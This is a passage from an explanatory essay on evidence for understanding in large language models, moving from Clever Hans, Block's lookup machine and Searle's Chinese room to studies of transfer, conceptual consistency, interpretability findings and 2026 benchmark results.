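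These results show that Hans didn't understand arithmetic, but they don't show that he understood nothing. A newspaper article of 1904, quoted in Pfungst's book, had already suggested that the long lessons had taught him to detect signs too faint for people to notice. Hans never seemed to look at the objects he was supposed to count, but he tried hard to see the questioner when the blinders were on. He may have grasped that his bread and carrots depended on stopping at the right moment, or he may simply have formed a habit of stopping at the jerk. Pfungst's tests can't distinguish between these possibilities. To do that, an experimenter would have had to change the connection between stopping and the reward, perhaps by rewarding Hans only if he tapped once more after the jerk, or to make the reward unappealing, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats.

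### The machine that looks everything up

Hans failed as soon as Pfungst changed the relevant condition, but Block describes a machine that would respond sensibly throughout any conversation of up to an hour. He uses it to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. By intelligence he means having thought or reason, but the example applies equally to understanding.

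Two people can type an enormous but finite number of different conversations in an hour. In principle, a team of programmers could list every one in which one side's replies are sensible, and a machine could store the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. After each further sentence from the person, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it makes jokes and gives opinions, because a programmer thought of each of them in advance.

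To show that outward success can belong to someone else, Block describes a man, Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on, so his moves are brilliant but none of them is his own. Block rejects the idea that this applies to every machine people design. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its answers would be its own, just as a child's thoughts are her own although her parents brought her up.

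Nobody could build the machine. Suppose that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that a conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

Physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰. Block replies that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His reply succeeds against that claim, but it does much less to show that conversation is poor *evidence* of intelligence, since no machine we could actually meet would work this way.

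A smaller example shows why size matters. A table that gives an anchored yacht's heading for 36 wind directions, 10 wind speeds, 36 current directions and 10 current speeds has 129,600 entries. Adding 10 lengths of cable raises this to nearly 1.3 million. The rule that the vessel settles where the turning forces cancel takes one line, and it also covers a yacht anchored by the stern, which the table does not. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes human understanding as the growth of such compressed models of causes. Its example is the progress from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's law of gravity.

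Perhaps intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosive growth in searching. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that averting this explosion was the main task of intelligence. Block answers that adding this condition concedes his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also doubts that the condition is enough. A computer might imitate a person by calculating the path of every particle in her body, which needs no list of conversations, and Block thinks that it would not be intelligent either. This example is less convincing. The calculation would preserve every way in which one part of her brain depends on another, and it would produce answers that no programmer had thought of, so the objection to the list does not apply to it, though another might.

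### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that even a program that works out its answers would understand nothing. He imagined himself in a locked room with baskets of Chinese characters, which he couldn't read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to choose which characters to send back, purely by their shapes, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle doesn't understand the conversation, yet he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

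Searle accepted that brains are machines and that some machines can therefore think. His argument has the stronger form set out above, with "running a program" as K. It applies much more widely than Block's, because the rule book could contain methods for keeping records, making calculations and drawing conclusions rather than a list of answers.

Many critics reply that Searle should look for understanding in the whole system, which includes the rule book and his notes as well as him. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single nerve cell in her brain does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Block mentions a similar case, in which someone who knows only English memorises replies in Chinese.

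Searle's answer to his critics is weaker than it seems. They claimed that the whole process might understand Chinese, even if the man carrying it out does not. If Searle had memorised the rules and someone warned him in Chinese that the roof was about to fall in, he would reply sensibly but stay where he was, because he wouldn't know what the warning meant. This shows that the man who speaks English hasn't understood, but his ignorance is no more evidence against the critics' claim when the process takes place in his head than when it takes place in a room. The critics, however, have shown only that the whole process could understand.

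Another reply is that if cameras and motors connected the characters to the world, the system could look at the roof and leave. Searle objected that the man inside would merely receive more symbols, some of them from a camera, without knowing where they came from, but this objection again concerns only the man. Connections to the world would give the system what the ant lacked and make it easier to argue that the symbols mean something to the system, but they would not settle the matter, since a turbine also has a sensor and a motor.

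### Four kinds of evidence

| Case | What the case removes | What remains | What would expose the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam's ant | a causal connection with Churchill | a resemblance | asking for a second picture |
| Clever Hans | use of the right cue | right answers | hiding the answer from the questioner |
| Block's machine | compact processing | right answers for an hour | a longer conversation, or a look inside |
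| Chinese room | meaning, if Searle is right | right answers, perhaps from general methods | no agreed test |

An examiner who wants to know whether a student understands something usually asks about a case that wasn't in the lectures. The mathematician Alan Turing compared his proposed test of machines, in which a judge questions them in writing, to an oral examination of this kind. As Rapaport recalls, Turing said that such examinations reveal whether someone really understands a thing or has learned it "parrot fashion". Correct answers about new cases are good evidence that a student understands, because nobody can memorise the answers to every possible question. They are weaker evidence for a system that may have stored far more than any student could. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in such a system. The examiner therefore needs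 to know which cases the system has already encountered.

Changing the conditions of a test helps to show what a right answer depends on. Pfungst left the card the same and changed only what the questioner knew. A thorough tester would also change things that shouldn't matter. Someone who understands an anchored yacht will change their answer if the hull is made twice as deep, but not if it is painted red. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a language program that, much like Hans, relied on an irrelevant cue, the presence of words such as "not".

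A person who understands something can often discover that she has made a mistake without anyone telling her. Suppose a skipper expects her yacht to settle facing north-east, but it settles facing north. She may suspect that the current is stronger than the chart shows, or that her wind gauge reads too high, and she can check each of these. The turbine with the fan blowing on its sensor has brought its reading to zero, so its controller has nothing to correct. An engineer could add a program that compares the turbine's output with what the wind speed should produce, and sounds an alarm when the output is a third too low. But the program would detect only the kind of error that the engineer had foreseen. A system that can work out which of its many assumptions was wrong gives stronger evidence of understanding.

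These tests would not expose Block's machine within its hour, because the programmers could have written suitable replies to all of them, including convincing admissions of error. We would have to look inside the machine to find the list of replies. Inspection has limits too, because it is easier to recognise a mechanism that is too poor for understanding than one that is rich enough. Block admits that he can't say exactly what his machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" that may have to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving.

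Even so, an inspector can look for signs that a system's answers depend on one another in the right way. Suppose a program answers questions about sailing, and one of its internal states seems to represent wind strength. The inspector can increase the value of that state without changing the question. If the program then predicts bigger waves, recommends less sail and predicts that an anchored yacht will lie closer to the wind, its answers share a single model of what wind does. If only the answer about waves changes, the program probably has a separate rule for each subject.

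## Evidence of understanding in language models

A large language model takes text, split into words and parts of words called tokens, and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

During training, a separate program hides the next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make the right token more probable. As The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains, developers then train the model further on conversations, instructions and people's choices between answers.

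None of this settles whether a model understands anything, because very different mechanisms could predict the same token. One might look up stored sentences, like Block's machine, while another might compute which way a current would push a yacht and then put the result into words. Researchers were evenly divided in a 2022 survey reported by Mitchell and Krakauer, in which 51% of 480 specialists in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense.

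### Transfer: from orbits to forces

Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where Mars will be next year. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and also applies to tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

Their model was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with 109 million weights. Instead of words it read the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The team turned each coordinate into one of 7,000 tokens, each covering about 2 million kilometres. The model then predicted orbits in solar systems it had not met before, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions match the true values, and 1 is a perfect match.)

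The team next trained the model briefly on a related task, which was to give the force on each planet. Newton's law says that

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, the team supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the model's answers for the rest were poor. They then trained it on thousands of systems and used a search program to find the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was

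F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))

which leaves out distance altogether, as did two of the others. The data were not to blame, because a very simple method that could read the true masses, positions and velocities led the search program to Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. Models that nearly always chose legal moves tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. But prior training on game records still helped with a new task, deciding which colour had more discs on the board. A transformer with that training got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for one without it.

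*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the failure to the tokens. Neighbouring positions start training as unrelated symbols, and the original model never fully learned which were close together. Liu and colleagues instead gave their models ordinary coordinates, adding noise so that the models would learn to cope with small errors. They then varied how many past positions a model could use. With 100, the model's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9), whereas with only two it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

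Some algebra shows why. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

To predict a planet's next position from only the last two, a model also needs the acceleration, which is proportional to the force in Newton's laws. A model given 100 positions can instead continue the ellipse that Kepler described. In these experiments, continuing the ellipse gave better long-range predictions because noise disturbed it less, so training for prediction alone favoured that method.

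This result is a good reason not to conclude from one failure that transformers cannot learn physical laws, but it does not yet show transfer. Liu and colleagues found the force inside the model, but they did not test the model on a new task to see which law it would apply. All their planets circled a sun of the same mass, so the model never had to learn how mass affects the force. They also chose the limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

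Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three general models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had presumably met Newton's law many times in their training. For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and a number for ten of them, and had to supply the other numbers. The numbers were forces, but the instructions did not say so. Most of the answers were poor. A good physics student might have tried multiplying each number by the square of the planet's distance from its sun, which would have given the same result every time because the masses stay the same within one system. The test is weak evidence about understanding, because a model might know how gravity works and still not recognise that the unlabelled numbers were gravitational forces.

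### Consistency: defining a concept and using it

Examiners can judge a person from a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that an exam designed for people is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand things as people do. They call a set of questions a "keystone" if any person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it passes the keystone but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

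"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could apply concepts they had defined correctly. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the models' definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, a model was asked to recognise examples of it, produce one, or edit one to fit. The models failed at producing examples 40% of the time, and at editing them equally often. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no.

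The reported failure rate for recognising examples is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the models were wrong in only about 27% of cases.

A more serious weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. The argument assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but teachers know many students who can recite the definition of an analogy and then fail to spot one. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person with the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. They also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct uses as well as the definition, but the models did only slightly better on ten further questions. Getting ten questions in a row right is hard, though, since someone who is right 90% of the time would do it only about 35% of the time.

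The team also had models check their own work. In one procedure, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to classify it in a separate conversation. In another, a model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. On both scales, 0 means the model's responses were always consistent with each other and 1 means they were no more consistent than chance.

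| Model | Disagreement about its own examples | Disagreement about its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

If both procedures measured how coherent a model's concepts are, they should rank the models in roughly the same order, but the two rankings are nearly reversed. Mancoridis and colleagues call the second figure a lower bound on misunderstanding because either the answer or the grade must be wrong. That is true if the question has one clear answer, but the error could be a slip, and people make slips about things they understand. The experiments do show that a correct definition from these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, was poor evidence that they could use the concept.

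Route-finding gives a clearer case of inconsistency. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that a model he and others had trained on directions around Manhattan gave accurate routes 99% of the time. When the team tried to reconstruct the map that its routes implied, they found invented streets, including some that jumped across Central Park. Someone who checked only the routes would have thought that the model knew the city.

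Irrelevant details can also upset a model's answers. The Yale Review describes a test in which researchers at Apple added such details to simple arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the total, which is 190. All the models tested did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals. A child might also subtract the five smaller kiwis, but that child probably couldn't solve advanced mathematics problems, as some of these systems can.

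### Mechanism: what happens inside

Some of the best-known evidence about what happens inside a language model comes from experiments with the board game Othello. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on records of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It chose legal moves even after an opening they had kept out of its training. They trained probes to read the board from the model's internal activity, and the best got only 1.7% of squares wrong. They then altered the activity so that it represented a different board, and the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. So the model was using its information about the board, whereas the anchored yacht makes no use of its own heading.

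Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the board was easier to read from the model if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". They also noticed that the model seemed to rely on the board less towards the end of a game. In 2024 other researchers found that the same kind of model used many narrow rules, such as one that applied only when a player moved to a certain square with certain neighbours occupied. The model seems to have used both a representation of the board and a collection of shortcuts.

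*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses such findings to distinguish three grades of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of one thing, state-of-the-world understanding if it connects things into facts and tracks changes, and principled understanding if it has a rule that unifies many facts. The Othello model is the paper's main example of tracking changes.

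Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes, rather than merely accompanying the topic. It is less clear that this is understanding, since a wind turbine's sensor reading also affects what the turbine does. The range of descriptions that activate the pattern is better evidence that the model has a concept of the bridge.

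The best example of a rule is in a tiny model that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers "modulo 113", which means starting again from 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12. In this arithmetic 55 + 71 is 13. The model first memorised the sums in its training and did badly on others. After about 10,000 passes through the same sums, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it was treating numbers as angles on a circle. To add a and b, it gave each possible answer c a score equal to the sum, over five values of k, of

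cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

With k = 1, the right answer to 55 + 71 modulo 113, which is 13, scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998. With k = 20, 14 falls to 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998. Since 30 scores only 0.59 with k = 1, adding the two scores puts 13 clearly ahead of both. This method covers all 12,769 possible sums without storing any of them. The researchers disabled the rest of the network to measure how well the method worked alone. Block's machine lacks this kind of compact processing, though a model that can only add on a circle understands very little.

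The evidence is more mixed in larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word that would end that line. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. A system that produces one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead and choose the earlier words to suit it. This answers the objection that such a model never plans beyond the next word, but it does not show what the model understands about rabbits.

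The same group also traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One process estimates the total at around 92, while others determine that it ends in 95 and that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and report that it can include very poor ones. For example, some models contain a process that checks whether a conclusion follows logically, but other processes that respond to whether the statements are plausible can outweigh it. The model then rejects a valid argument because it mentions something implausible, such as apples that are institutions. People make this mistake too, but they can often notice it and set plausibility aside.

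One way to separate good mechanisms from poor ones is to remove parts of a model. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment that removed the weights that matter only in a few special cases. The model became much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. So at least some of what these models do depends on general methods and not on recitation. Researchers still have to find out case by case how much of a particular answer depends on general methods, and they can trace only a small fraction of what a large model does.

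### The results of 2026

Many sceptics once argued that models trained on text would soon reach a limit. In 2022 Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if its training lasted "until the heat death of the universe". Results since then have far exceeded what most such arguments implied.

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems whose hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43 between them, but the corrections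 cannot explain most of the rise.

A system cannot get such scores by repeating textbook definitions. The result does not directly refute LeCun and Browning, since developers no longer train their systems on language alone. It also does not show whether the same system would be misled by an irrelevant detail, such as the small size of some kiwis. But anyone who still says that these systems only repeat what they have read has to explain how they solve problems that specialists found hard.

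A high score can mislead if the answers were in the training data. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A low score can also mislead if the test contains mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored about 32% on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that specialists reviewed 56 of them and found mistakes in 21 of the problems themselves, but only five errors by the model. The low score was therefore partly due to faulty problems rather than a failure to understand the physics.

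GPT-6 Astra's results on another test, ARC-AGI-3, raise a different difficulty, because its score depended on the software used with it. The test consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules a player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of them, but no leading model scored more than about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

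Both figures are correct, because they describe different systems. The foundation uses the lower one to compare models from different companies. The higher one is more relevant to what the model can do with OpenAI's help. The harbour master had to make the same choice about whether "the yacht" included its crew. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes a model from the tools, memory and other software connected to it.

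What the added software does also matters. If it only stores the model's notes and returns them at the right moment, it is like a student's notebook, and few people would say that a student doesn't understand a game just because she took notes. If engineers had built knowledge of how such games work into the software, some of the understanding would be theirs, just as the brilliance of Jones's chess belonged to the grandmasters.

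### Three views of the failures

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that the field "remains deeply divided" over whether language models understand. It traces the sceptical side from Searle's Chinese room to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages without having seen what they are about. On this view, models match patterns even when they answer correctly, and their odd failures reveal this.

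The pattern-matching view explains the invented streets of Manhattan very well. It explains the model that adds correctly modulo 113 less well, because that model uses a general method that gives right answers to new sums. If a sceptic calls this method a pattern, "mere pattern-matching" becomes a weak criticism, because Newton's law is also a pattern in the sense of a rule that holds in every new case. The sceptic's better reply is Harnad's, that numbers are unusual because they need no connection with anything outside the symbols, whereas rain and kiwis do.

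Others think that the failures show an uneven or unfamiliar kind of understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested in 2023 that models which exploit correlations on an enormous scale might have a new, nonhuman form of understanding. The term "jagged intelligence", which The Yale Review applies to today's systems, describes the same unevenness but doesn't imply understanding. This view can explain why a system solves research problems and fails at a child's sum, but it could fit any other evidence too. To be worth holding, it has to predict where models will fail, for instance where a shallow process and a good one give different answers, as with the apples.

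A third group thinks the dispute is over an unclear word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model may lack understanding if understanding requires an adequate internal model of the world, but may have it on other accounts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* separates functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately in many tasks, from the human kind that comes with a body and experience, and attributes only the first to language models. Beckmann and Queloz's three grades of understanding serve a similar purpose. This view is the most useful of the three for designing experiments, because each term suggests something to test. However, people who agree on every result may still disagree about whether functional understanding counts as understanding.

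A reasonable person on either side should be able to say what result would count against them.

| Kind of evidence | What should trouble someone who sees only pattern-matching | What should trouble someone who sees understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | a model learns an invented law of gravity, found in no book, and applies that one law to new tasks | success on new problems disappears once testers remove similar problems from the training data |
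| Consistency | a model's mistakes fit together as a person's do, and irrelevant details leave its answers alone | new models still misuse concepts they define correctly, in tasks that people find easy when given the same test |
| Mechanism | altering one internal state changes every answer that ought to depend on it and leaves the rest alone | tracing a model's best answers leads mainly to stored examples and narrow rules |
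| Benchmark scores | high scores continue on problems written after training, with no help from added software | scores collapse when testers reword the problems |

Finer terms than "understanding" would be less useful if the abilities it covers always occurred together. In people they mostly do, which is why the single word has served well enough. A person who can solve research problems in mathematics can nearly always count kiwis, so an examiner who has seen the first does not check the second.
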